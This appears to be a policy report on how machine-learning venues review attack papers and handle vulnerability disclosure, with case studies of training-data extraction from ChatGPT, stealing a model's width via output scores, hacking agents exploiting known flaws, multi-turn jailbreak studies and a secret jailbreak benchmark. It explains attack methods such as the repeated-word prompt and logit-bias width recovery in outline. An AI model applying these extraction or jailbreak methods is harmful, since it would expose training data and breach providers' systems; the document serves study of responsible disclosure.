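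These figures do not show how many attack papers reviewers flagged, or how many of those the conference changed or rejected. Authors had little reason to fear the process in 2021, when it led to a single rejection, but that count does not show whether ethics reviewers improved the attack papers the conference accepted.

### ICML says little about vulnerabilities

ICML's 2026 *Research Ethics* policy has six categories for flagging a paper: discrimination, harmful applications, responsible research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. A jailbreak paper seems to belong under privacy and security, but the only example in that category concerns personal information that might identify someone. The policy doesn't mention telling a company about a flaw, agreeing on a publication date, or withholding part of a method.

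ICML refers readers to the NeurIPS Code "for a fuller discussion of these categories". The Code includes the sentence about following the owner's disclosure procedure, but it is unclear whether ICML intends this as a rule for its own authors or only as background reading. It is safer for authors to treat it as a rule, since a reviewer might.

The general instructions are more useful. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks that come directly from their methods and explain their decisions. ICML also strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing these risks. They do not have to fully address speculative uses of a general-purpose method, but the chatbot researchers could hardly rely on this exception, because they demonstrated the harmful use of their program.

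A reviewer at ICML might have more success flagging the same paper under legal compliance, where the examples include terms of use, because companies often forbid customers to attack their chatbots. The researchers could then have to defend a breach of contract without anyone asking whether the company knew about the flaw. The breach may deserve discussion, but the flaw is more dangerous to the chatbot's users.

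ICML's 2025 policy, *Publication Ethics*, had almost the same categories. For 2026, ICML added "prompt injection" as an example under research integrity. The term here refers to authors hiding instructions in a paper to get a favourable review from a language model. ICML had found such instructions in a handful of accepted papers in 2025. The example does not cover papers that study prompt injection as an attack on other people's systems.

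### TMLR expects defences

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) warns in its ethics guidelines that a new adversarial attack "might give unbalanced power to malicious entities". It expects authors who present such an attack to provide defences and other ways of reducing the harm, "as is standard in computer security".

TMLR adapted its guidelines from the ones NeurIPS published in 2021. It says it will judge submissions partly on the depth of their ethical discussion, and in rare cases it can reject a paper for violating key principles. If an attack paper doesn't discuss defences, a TMLR reviewer therefore has good grounds to ask for that discussion. The same request would be much harder to justify from the ICML categories.

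The comparison with computer security is only partly right, because vendors often write the fix in that field and TMLR does not mention them. Authors could meet TMLR's expectation by testing a simple filter on their own copy of a model, even if the company whose product they attacked learned of the problem from the published paper.

Requiring a defence can also make a paper worse. Authors who know how to break a chatbot may not know how to protect one, and a hurried defence may fail as soon as an attacker adapts to it, even though readers might think it solved the problem. TMLR allows better options by referring to "other mitigation strategies", which could reasonably include warning the company or withholding the working prompts. It would help authors if the journal listed these options explicitly.

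### Submissions to ICLR become public

ICLR has the most awkward rules for restricted attack research because it makes every submission public, even those it rejects. The deadline for the 2027 conference is 16 September 2026. After announcing its decisions on 9 December, ICLR will release all the papers and reviews and reveal the authors' names. NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private unless their authors ask the conference to publish them.

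If authors withdraw an ICLR paper after the deadline, it stays on the website permanently and ICLR adds their names at once. If the chatbot researchers told the company about their attack on the day they submitted, the company would have at most twelve weeks to repair the flaw. If it asked for more time in November, the researchers could no longer agree. They should therefore contact the company well before submitting, and leave out of the paper anything they would not want the public to see in December.

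ICLR lets authors show code to reviewers privately. Once the discussion forums open, authors can post a link that only their reviewers and area chairs can see. Code in the supplementary file becomes public with the paper. This difference is easy to miss because ICLR explains it in a list of frequently asked questions, and code released by mistake would stay public.

ICLR doesn't require an ethics statement, but recommends one for papers with "potentially harmful insights". Under the ICLR Code of Ethics, researchers should disclose a system's potential problems to "the appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy it. This is broader than the NeurIPS instruction, because it covers companies that build products on somebody else's model as well as the model's owner. But the Code has no procedure or timetable for disclosure, and it requires methods to be transparent and reproducible.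 ICLR promised to review the Code regularly, but the last review is dated August 2020, before the public had used chatbots like those researchers now attack.

Other conferences have copied this approach. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), a code for a European machine-learning conference, was inspired by ICLR. It tells researchers to avoid harm and minimise threats to security, and the organisers can reject papers that violate it. It does not cover vulnerability disclosure, although the organisers drafted it as recently as February 2026.

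### ACL Rolling Review and SaTML

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, has focused mainly on reducing unnecessary ethics flags. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive without a justification. Ethics chairs screen the flagged papers and pass on those that need a full review. Under the guidelines, reviewers should not flag a paper just because it lacks an ethics section, which is optional, or because its data could have harmful uses.

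This guidance does not mention attack papers or vulnerability disclosure. It also keeps the test of whether a risk falls outside the field's current norms. Jailbreak papers are now common, so a reviewer could easily conclude that even an unusually dangerous one falls within those norms. This test works poorly when the field may already be publishing too much.

Like NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review has a checklist, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Since 2025, ACL Rolling Review has also published the answers for accepted papers, as it announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Publishing the answers adds a useful check, because a company that never received a warning can now read what the authors claimed about their work's possible effects.

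SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, is closer in subject to the security conferences. IEEE's short call for papers for the March 2026 meeting listed "novel attacks on machine learning" as the first topic of interest. SaTML's reviewers are more likely than those at a general conference to know how disclosure works, whatever the written rules require.

### Does the review come too late?

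The complaint that ethics committees see a study too late also applies to machine-learning venues. NeurIPS and ICLR allow authors to post preprints during review, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for them, so an ethics reviewer may not know that an attack is already public.

Even without a preprint, an ethics reviewer's advice to notify the affected company arrives late. At NeurIPS in 2026, reviewing began on 29 May and authors received their reviews almost eight weeks later. A company that is notified only because of that advice could not use those weeks to fix the flaw.

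The usual reply is that the rules influence authors long before review. The NeurIPS organisers had this in mind when they replaced a separate statement with a checklist. Researchers know the questions in advance, so they can contact a company early and decide what to leave out before they post a preprint. This is especially plausible for disclosure, because a researcher who waits until the week of the deadline cannot give a company three months' notice.

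There is little evidence that it happens, however. The share of flagged papers at NeurIPS fell in 2023, the year the Code of Ethics appeared, which might mean that authors had prepared better, or equally that reviewers had stopped flagging papers for no reason, as they often had the year before. Someone could test the claim by checking whether more attack papers reported contacting a company after 2023 than before, while allowing for the growing number of companies with an address for such reports.

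The current NeurIPS checklist encourages authors who prepare for its questions to make an attack reproducible, but gives them little reason to warn the affected company. At ICLR, the submission deadline may have more influence than any ethics rule, because authors who submit an unredacted attack no longer control when the public sees it.

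## Extraction attacks on commercial language models: a waiting period and a withheld number

Machine-learning conferences mostly let authors decide when to warn a company and what to keep from the public. Two overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, faced these decisions in 2023 and 2024 after attacking OpenAI's models. The first group got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, waited 90 days and then published the whole attack. The second measured the internal size of several OpenAI models and published its method, but withheld the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI sold to developers. Within days, a team at the University of Southern California, working independently, published an estimate of that size.

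### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. An attacker who makes a model reproduce these passages may obtain somebody's contact details or part of a copyrighted book. Companies train chatbots further to behave like helpful assistants, and this seemed to have solved the problem. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT with random snippets of text, and only 0.02 per cent of its output consisted of long passages copied from the web.

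The researchers then found that asking the model to repeat one word forever could make it drift into unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied verbatim from the training data. The model copied training data about 150 times as often under this attack. For $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, some containing personal details that identified dozens of people.

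OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers checked whether the model had memorised these passages, rather than made them up, by searching for them in a nine-terabyte collection of web text built from four public datasets. They counted only exact matches at least 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In an earlier test on recent news articles, they had found no accidental matches longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. The method misses training text that is missing from the public datasets, so the true amount of copying was probably higher. Other researchers could build the same collection, although the searches took three weeks on a very large computer.

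### The 90-day wait

The researchers give the dates in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper. On 31 July the team matched the output to a public dataset and realised what it had found. The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

The paper calls 90 days the standard period, a convention taken from computer security. That is longer than the six weeks software makers customarily got at the time of the Megamos Crypto case, but half as long as hardware makers got.

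The weaker part of the timetable was the month before the 90 days began, when the team understood the flaw but had not told OpenAI. In early August, several other people independently discovered the same trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Luckily, they did not realise that the strange text was training data. In the rules it introduced for its 2025 conference, USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it, which would have discouraged this delay. A short message on 1 August would have given OpenAI an extra month, with very little downside for the team.

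The preprint disclosed the attack in full, including the prompt, a complete transcript of one conversation and the 100 longest extracted passages. A trick this simple could hardly have been redacted, so a delay was the only restriction that could work.

Printing the passages also let readers check them online without repeating the attack, which became important once the attack stopped working on OpenAI's model. Printing them exposed little new information, because the researchers counted a passage as memorised only if it matched text in a public dataset.

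The 90 days gave OpenAI enough time to block the trick but probably not to fix its cause. In their blog post, the authors distinguish an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could stop the exploit with a filter that rejected requests to repeat a word many times, but the model would still contain the memorised text, and somebody might find another way to get it out.

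### What changed in the peer-reviewed version

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) found another way themselves. They described it in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, which appeared at ICLR more than a year later with a slightly different title and a new second author. The paper presents two attacks, the first of which uses the repeated word. The second used fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. It extracted training data in more than 23 per cent of attempts and could reconstruct particular documents, such as news articles.

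The ICLR paper also revises the claims about the first attack. It now counts 27,171 memorised passages from the same $200 of queries. The preprint had said that, as far as the researchers knew, the attack did not work on any other commercial model they had tested. The ICLR paper reports extracting 23 passages from Google's Gemini for $113. That number is tiny, but it suggests that other companies had reason to read the preprint carefully.

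By this time the repeated-word attack no longer worked on ChatGPT. The researchers expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without major changes to the service. They say they worked with the affected companies before releasing the paper.

ICLR had no say in the most important decision about disclosure, because the first attack had been public for over a year. Its reviewers could ask for better evidence, but they could not give OpenAI more time or ask the researchers to remove the prompt. The researchers had chosen the 90-day wait privately, and OpenAI had to accept it.

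### Why output scores reveal a model's width

To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width, *h*. The last layer is a fixed grid of weights, *W*, that converts this list into the scores. The scores can therefore vary in at most *h* independent ways, however many prompts someone tries. If *h* were 3, the scores for a fourth prompt would normally be a mixture of the scores for the first three. Researchers can put the scores from many prompts into a table, *Q*, with one column per prompt, and count the columns that are not mixtures of earlier ones. This count is the rank of *Q*, and rank(*Q*) ≤ *h*. It normally rises with each new prompt until it reaches *h*, then stops. Because computers round numbers, later columns are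 not exact mixtures, so researchers look for a sudden drop in how much each further independent direction contributes to the scores.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this property into an attack. The researchers knew of no company that gave customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI and Google showed the scores of the few highest-scoring tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features over many queries, the researchers could reconstruct the full list.

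The same data reveal the last layer, but only in scrambled form. Many different grids of weights would produce identical scores, and the authors prove that nobody can tell from the scores alone which one the company uses. They could not extend the attack to earlier layers, so it could not copy a whole model. Width is still commercially interesting because it often indicates roughly how large a model is, and OpenAI had declined to publish such details about GPT-4.

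The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before attacking five of its models. The last column includes estimates for models whose final layer they did not copy.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
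| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper is inconsistent about the last column. Its main text reports that both attacks worked on all five models, but according to the notes to its results, the researchers did not copy the last layer of the final three, to keep the weights secure. The notes are more believable, because the paper gives measured errors only for ada and babbage, and the researchers mention only those two when they describe copying a layer in their blog post.

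### What the authors withheld and deleted

The blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the history of the attack. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and sent warnings in December. After 90 days Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later that month.

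The researchers warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. They also warned several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there. This was more thorough than the warning in the Megamos Crypto case. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable to this attack because the company had never let customers adjust token scores.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed. They published the other three widths, judging that disclosure would do no harm because OpenAI had retired those models. OpenAI privately confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right.

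The researchers then deleted their data. They later thought of a way to tell from the scores which of two common methods a model uses to rescale its internal numbers. They could test it on ada and babbage, but not on the gpt-3.5-turbo models, because they had already deleted those scores. Keeping the scores would have been risky, though, since anyone who stole the file could have calculated the withheld widths. An independent custodian, like the one Paul Keim suggested after the botulinum affair, could have kept the file safe and let the researchers run the extra test.

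### Checking a result with a number missing

Readers have to trust the authors and OpenAI about gpt-3.5-turbo, but they can check the method on models that anyone can download. Carlini and colleagues tested it on six such models whose widths were already public. Their measurement was exact or off by one for five of the six. For the largest, a version of Meta's LLaMA, they measured the width correctly as 8,192.

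The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757. The authors inspected the model, a check readers can repeat, and found that it used only 757 independent directions at its normal numerical precision. The other eleven were very faint and appeared only in more precise calculations. The method therefore measures the width a model uses, which may be slightly smaller than the width its designers chose.

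The authors also released code that imitates OpenAI's service on the reader's own computer. According to the instructions indexed by Ecosyste.ms, people can use it to test attacks and defences, though it stopped working on the real service on 3 March 2024.

OpenAI's private confirmation adds useful evidence because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an attack on its own products. Only one of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, while nine worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company competes with OpenAI. Outsiders still cannot check the two withheld measurements, but the paper's main claim does not depend on them, because the table includes three other commercial models.

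Despite the missing numbers, the paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. ICML has no specific policy on withheld results and hardly needed one in this case. The authors had removed two results but left the methods section complete, so reviewers could judge the science almost as well as with the full results.

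### Another team fills in the blank

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness, which they reported in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024, before OpenAI changed its service, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo. The count of independent directions levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650, and they guessed that the model's true width was 4,096.

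They chose the lower figure for two reasons. Designers traditionally make the width a power of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measurement. Faulty outputs could also have made the count too high, since each one looks like a new direction.

Neither reason is conclusive. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and neither are the widths of GPT-2 XL and some versions of LLaMA. About 500 of the nearly 6,000 outputs, or roughly one in twelve, would have had to be faulty to raise a count of 4,096 to 4,600. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this possibility but do not show that it happened. They also tested a newer version of gpt-3.5-turbo than either of the two that Carlini's group measured, and OpenAI may have changed the width between versions.

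The public therefore got a plausible guess at the model's width and a rough upper limit, while OpenAI and Carlini's group kept the confirmed figure private. The guess was probably good enough for a competitor. Finlayson and colleagues inferred from the guessed width that the model had around 7 billion active parameters (learned numbers), because most known models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters at a time.

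The redaction could not have stopped this team, which had collected its data before Carlini's paper came out. It might have slowed people who learned the method from the paper, but only because OpenAI had already changed its service. If customers could still combine the two features, any reader with about $1,000 could have recovered both withheld numbers. A withheld result stays secret only while the published method is too expensive to use on the same target.

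Withholding the number mainly protected OpenAI's commercial secrecy, whereas omitting the sentence from the car-key paper was supposed to make thefts harder. Knowing the width of gpt-3.5-turbo would not help anyone break into anything. Carlini's group saw no immediate practical consequences even from copying the last layer, and Finlayson's team thought that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. The redaction was still a reasonable concession. The researchers got permission to run the attack and confirmation that it had worked, and readers lost only two numbers that were not needed for the argument.

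Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for companies to fix the leak, because they thought its benefits to customers outweighed the harm to providers. The scores identify a model almost like a fingerprint, so customers could use them to notice when a company quietly replaced the model they were paying for, or to catch a company selling somebody else's free model under its own name. OpenAI and Google evidently disagreed, and their restrictions made this kind of checking more expensive for honest customers too.

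### The defences and later research

Google and OpenAI both limited customers' ability to see token scores and adjust them in the same query. The attack is still possible without that combination, because an attacker can work out the scores by adjusting them and seeing which token the model outputs, but it costs about ten times as much, according to Carlini's group. Removing the adjustment feature would have been safer, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping unwanted words out of answers.

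Carlini's group also suggested that a company could make its model appear wider than it is by adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. This would fool outside auditors as well as attackers, which makes a company's private confirmation more valuable.

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that higher costs would protect OpenAI for long. Once someone has collected enough full sets of scores from a model, they can reconstruct each new set with far fewer queries, and they can share the collection with others. But the collection works only for the model it came from, so an attacker has to pay the full price again after OpenAI replaces the last layer.

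Later studies looked at what else a model's outputs reveal. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) takes it as established that a last layer can be copied, and examines whether an efficient method could copy an entire model of a simpler, more mathematical kind. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the few top scores an ordinary service shows can still reveal details of an input that the user never asked about. Predictions of these details were better than chance with as few as 100 examples. This leak differs from the one that exposed the width, and limiting score adjustments does not stop it.

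For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tested commercial models in August and September 2025, notified the affected companies shortly afterwards, and again waited 90 days before publishing. A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of both earlier attack papers, posted the results in January 2026. Safeguards made some difference, since GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and eventually refused to continue, but the researchers concluded that extraction of memorised text was still a risk for commercial models. More than two years after OpenAI received the first warning, companies had blocked one exploit without removing the vulnerability, much as researchers had predicted.

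### Hosted services and downloadable models

OpenAI could protect every customer from the width attack by changing its own systems on 3 March, without anyone having to install anything. Shevlane and Dafoe count this kind of central fix in favour of disclosure. It makes a 90-day wait reasonable for a hosted service when the fix is a filter or a restriction.

The wait is much less useful for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nasr's group also extracted memorised text from several of these, including LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon, and sent early drafts to the models' makers. They obtained about 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from the largest LLaMA model they tested. The model's maker could not remove these sequences from the copies people already had. A filter would not help either, since an attacker running their own copy could leave it out.

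The makers could still use the warning when they trained their next models. The study suggests, for example, that training a model for longer than is most economical makes it leak more. A change to training takes longer than 90 days and protects only people who switch to the new version.

Open-weight models, however, are better for checking results. Anyone can still download LLaMA or Pythia and repeat the experiments in both papers, but the original results for ChatGPT now depend on what the researchers recorded. Nasr's group printed its transcript and its longest extracted passages, which readers can examine. Carlini's group deleted the gpt-3.5-turbo scores, and only OpenAI could now settle a dispute about those two measurements.

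## Language-model hacking and jailbreak studies: which details authors withhold

The researchers who measured OpenAI's models could leave out two numbers without weakening their argument. Researchers who build hacking agents have a harder time deciding what to withhold, because their main result is usually a working tool. A hacking agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and reads the result. The same program can help a company find weaknesses in its own network or help a criminal attack someone else's.

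### What 54 papers on hacking agents disclose

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited how papers that present a hacking agent report on ethics. The current version, revised in 2026, covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 peer-reviewed papers by searching Scopus, a research database, and 19 preprints by following citations to two early papers. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

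They scored each paper on eleven dimensions, drawn mostly from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Five cover the discussion of ethics: whether the paper has an ethics section, who benefits from the work, and whether the authors weigh benefits against harms, recognise that criminals could use the agent, and consider how better models would change the risk. Two cover the experiment's safeguards and any review by an ethics board. Three cover disclosure: whether the authors told vendors about new vulnerabilities, whether they told model companies about bypassed safeguards, and how they released their code and prompts. The last is advice for defenders.

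Of the 54 papers, 37 per cent had a separate ethics section and another 31 per cent mentioned ethics elsewhere. While 57 per cent acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, only 15 per cent reported a concrete step to prevent it, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Most (91 per cent) described precautions for controlling the agent during the experiments, but these do not protect the public once someone else runs the code.

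Happe and Cito's figures for their two groups of papers imply that 39 per cent of the papers made their code public and 11 per cent withheld it but printed the offensive prompts, which tell the model how to attack. The figures also imply that only 7 per cent said they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons, and that 43 per cent did not discuss availability.

| | Peer-reviewed papers | Preprints |
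|---|---|---|
| Released code, or printed prompts without code | 14 | 13 |
| Restricted access and gave security as the reason | 0 | 4 |
| Released neither and did not discuss availability | 21 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 19 |

All four papers that openly restricted access were preprints. Most of the peer-reviewed papers released neither code nor prompts and did not explain why, so their reviewers evidently did not insist on an explanation. This silence is weak evidence of caution, because some of these authors may have wanted to protect a commercial product or may never have tidied their code. Papers that released nothing were also less likely to mention misuse (44 per cent) than those that released code or prompts (70 per cent).

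Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none reported telling the company that made the model. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a by-product of their work, too ordinary to report to the company. The company needs the warning either way, but authors would normally have to say whom they had warned if the bypass were their main result, as it is in a jailbreak paper.

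The audit records only what authors wrote, and some of them may have warned a company without mentioning it. One of the two auditors did the original coding, with two language models as a check, and five of the papers came from the auditors' own group. The main limitation is that only one of the 54 papers, PentestGPT, appeared at any of the four leading security conferences. USENIX Security published it with public code in 2024, before making ethics sections compulsory. The audit is therefore a much better guide to smaller venues than to the strictest ones.

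### Eighty papers on attacking and defending language models

Lent and colleagues studied an older and broader group of 80 peer-reviewed papers from an archive of language-processing research. Sixty were published between 2019 and 2023, and 20 in 2024. The papers cover inputs that make a model give wrong answers, hidden triggers planted during training, the recovery of private data, and defences against these attacks.

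Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. Misuse came up in 37 per cent, and some researchers claimed that their work carried no risk. None of the papers reported coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues also followed the links to code and found that 36 per cent of the papers had no usable code, counting those with broken links or empty folders.

The lack of disclosure is less alarming because many of the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or old free ones such as Google's BERT, for which a warning would have achieved little. But those who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not say whether they had warned anyone either. Disclosure also takes more work in this field than in ordinary software security, because a company may have to retrain a model to remove a flaw, and researchers who test dozens of models would have to write to dozens of organisations.

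Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. This timetable just about fits ICLR's calendar if researchers write to the company by the day they submit the paper. For open-weight models, Lent and colleagues say researchers should at least try to alert the maker or the website that hosts the model.

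They advise releasing a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates the attack, whenever appropriate. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, whereas busy defenders need something they can run. Researchers who withhold code should explain why in the paper and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

The advice to explain is good, and it would have made the 23 papers in the other audit that gave no explanation much easier to judge. The suggestion that an attack too dangerous to release as code may also be too dangerous to publish is less convincing, because a description can show defenders what to look for without giving unskilled attackers code they can run.

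### The missing prompt in a 2024 study

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) withheld the prompt in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* but described almost everything else. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that a system's owner has not yet fixed. The team recreated 15 of them in an isolated environment and gave its agent the public description of each. Using GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one of the 15, even with five attempts. Nine other models and two widely used security scanners exploited none.

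The team named the agent's tools and the public software framework it used, and reported that the agent took only 91 lines of code. The team withheld the prompt "for ethical reasons" but offered it on request. According to Happe and Cito, the team also contacted the model's provider about the capability it had observed.

Without the prompt, readers cannot tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from its instructions. Fang and colleagues describe the prompt as detailed and say it encouraged the agent to be creative and to keep trying. It could also have contained hints that happened to suit these 15 flaws. The comparison between models is uncertain too, because a prompt that works well with GPT-4 might work badly with the other nine. The scanners' score of zero is easier to interpret, because the researchers explain that they could not run the scanners on several of the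 flaws. The score is therefore partly a result of using tools unsuited to the task.

Even with the prompt, readers could not be sure how the agent succeeded. Heldt, Turk and colleagues point out in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) that tests based on public vulnerabilities can expose an agent to published exploits and fixes. A high score may then mean that the agent found an answer rather than worked one out. Fang and colleagues partly answer this objection. Eleven of the flaws they tested became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them, so it cannot simply have memorised those solutions. But it could also search the web, and readers would need a record of its actions to rule out that it had looked up an exploit.

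The prompt was only 1,056 tokens long, and anyone able to build the rest of the agent could have written another. Withholding it, like withholding the collections of jailbreaks, mostly stopped people with little skill. The six papers in the audit that did the opposite, printing prompts without code, probably made a worse choice, because missing code is not much of an obstacle if an agent needs only 91 lines of it.

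Other researchers later cited the result without these qualifications. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) presents the 87 per cent as a demonstrated result. The passage does not mention the missing prompt, the five attempts or the test set of only 15 flaws.

The broad claim is much easier to believe now than it was in 2024. Heldt and colleagues tested newer agents on 209 public vulnerabilities, and the strongest attacker, which used GPT-5.5, succeeded on 201. These were mostly memory-handling flaws, and the agents received crash reports, so the result cannot confirm the earlier figure. It does suggest that a prompt written for GPT-4 no longer needs protecting. The 2024 team could publish the prompt today at little risk, and readers could then check what it contained.

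### ADVERSA: released scores, withheld prompts

Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, also withheld prompts in *ADVERSA*, the study of long conversations with chatbots. Owiredu-Ashley trained a language model to attack three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacking model pursued five harmful objectives with each of them, in conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three commercial models scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A conversation counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them scored the same reply 4 or higher, which happened in 4 of the 15 conversations.

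The author withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two of the five objectives, but offers summaries of those two objectives to verified safety researchers. The released material includes the evaluation code, the scores and the judges' written reasons. Readers can use it to check the count of four jailbreaks, see where the judges disagreed and run the same test with new prompts.

It is less clear whether readers can examine the chatbots' replies. The author lists conversation logs among the released material, but also says that the generated content stayed in secured logs and that nobody distributed it. Readers who have only the scores must trust the judges' opinion of text that neither the public nor reviewers can see.

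Three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round, when the attack consisted of a single prompt. Because the prompts are missing, readers cannot check whether they asked for something the chatbot should have refused. The judges could not check this either, since they saw only the objective and the reply.

The author withheld these prompts but listed the trained attacker model among the material for release. This is odd, because anyone with powerful enough hardware could use that model to write new prompts.

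The results would have been unreliable even with full release, because *ADVERSA* ran only one conversation for each combination of objective and chatbot. The author warns against treating any result as a stable property of a model. A planned experiment with 6,000 conversations proved too expensive. The attacker also refused to attack in three rounds, all against Gemini, which made Gemini look slightly more resistant than it was. *ADVERSA* is a preprint and names no conference or journal that reviewed it, and a reviewer would probably have asked for more conversations before asking for the prompts.

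### Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Heldt and colleagues had a stronger reason for secrecy. Their October 2026 study tested agents on the 209 public vulnerabilities and in five private software environments. These environments included real flaws that the team had reported to those responsible but that were still unpatched, so publishing the exploits would have put users at immediate risk. In each environment, some agents tried to exploit a flaw and others tried to repair it. Repair scores were higher in two environments, and attack scores were higher in the other three.

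The team withheld the names of the programs, the types of weakness, the exploit instructions, the patches, the detailed scoring rules and the records of what the agents did. It released an anonymised result for each run and the scripts that turn these results into the paper's tables. Readers can recompute every table and find arithmetic errors, but they cannot check whether a run deserved its score. The researchers wrote the grading programs themselves and designed them to be fair "to the best of our knowledge", but only someone with access to the private files could confirm that they are fair.

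In one study, a defending agent changed the software in each of 117 rounds, and an attacking agent then tried to defeat the repair. The attacker won if it succeeded or if the repair stopped the program from working properly. It won 115 rounds, but the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what had happened to the patch. An outsider with the patches and test records could separate the broken repairs from the successful attacks, but the public tables do not provide enough information to do so.

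The researchers also want to keep the answers out of the training data of future models, which might otherwise repeat a known solution instead of solving the problem. Fixing a flaw makes its exploit much less dangerous, but publishing the exploit would still spoil the test, so this second reason for secrecy lasts indefinitely. The team invites other researchers to apply for controlled access and promises to help them reproduce the whole study. It would also help if the team said which files are secret only until a patch is ready and which will stay private to protect the test.

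The manuscript is written for anonymous review and does not report an acceptance. The team says it will take access requests through the review process, so reviewers could see the private material before recommending a decision. The paper may therefore become a useful test of whether reviewers ask to see withheld material.

### A benchmark that keeps its attacks secret

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withhold the most of the three. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that creates standard tests for AI systems. For this benchmark, it sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The requests covered eleven kinds of harm. The results include eleven attacks, all taken from existing papers, practitioners' reports and submissions from others. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08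 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent for jailbreaks.

MLCommons does not reveal which attacks it used, how it rewrote the requests or the code it used to rewrite them. It also withholds parts of the automated judge, including its models and decision thresholds. It does publish the classification of attack types, the procedures for choosing models and requests, the marking rules and the judge's measured error rates. These details let readers assess the test's design but are not enough to repeat the test.

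Withholding the exact test is meant to prevent misuse, and also to stop developers from training their models to pass it without making them safer in general. The second reason is stronger for a benchmark that MLCommons plans to keep using than for a single experiment, because every future result depends on the test staying secret.

MLCommons also withholds some results. It publishes an overall score for each model and an average score across all models for each kind of harm, but not each model's score for each kind of harm. The main reason is that it could not calculate reliable margins of error, because there were only 24 requests for each kind of harm and the automated judge made more mistakes than MLCommons had aimed for. It plans to publish more detailed figures when it can.

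For weapons capable of mass harm, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than the average score across models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish each model's score in future, because child-safety experts told them the figures would help organisations that deal with such abuse. They explain their redactions more carefully than most authors do. They based these decisions on the worst realistic harm, considering among other things whether the material has any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources.

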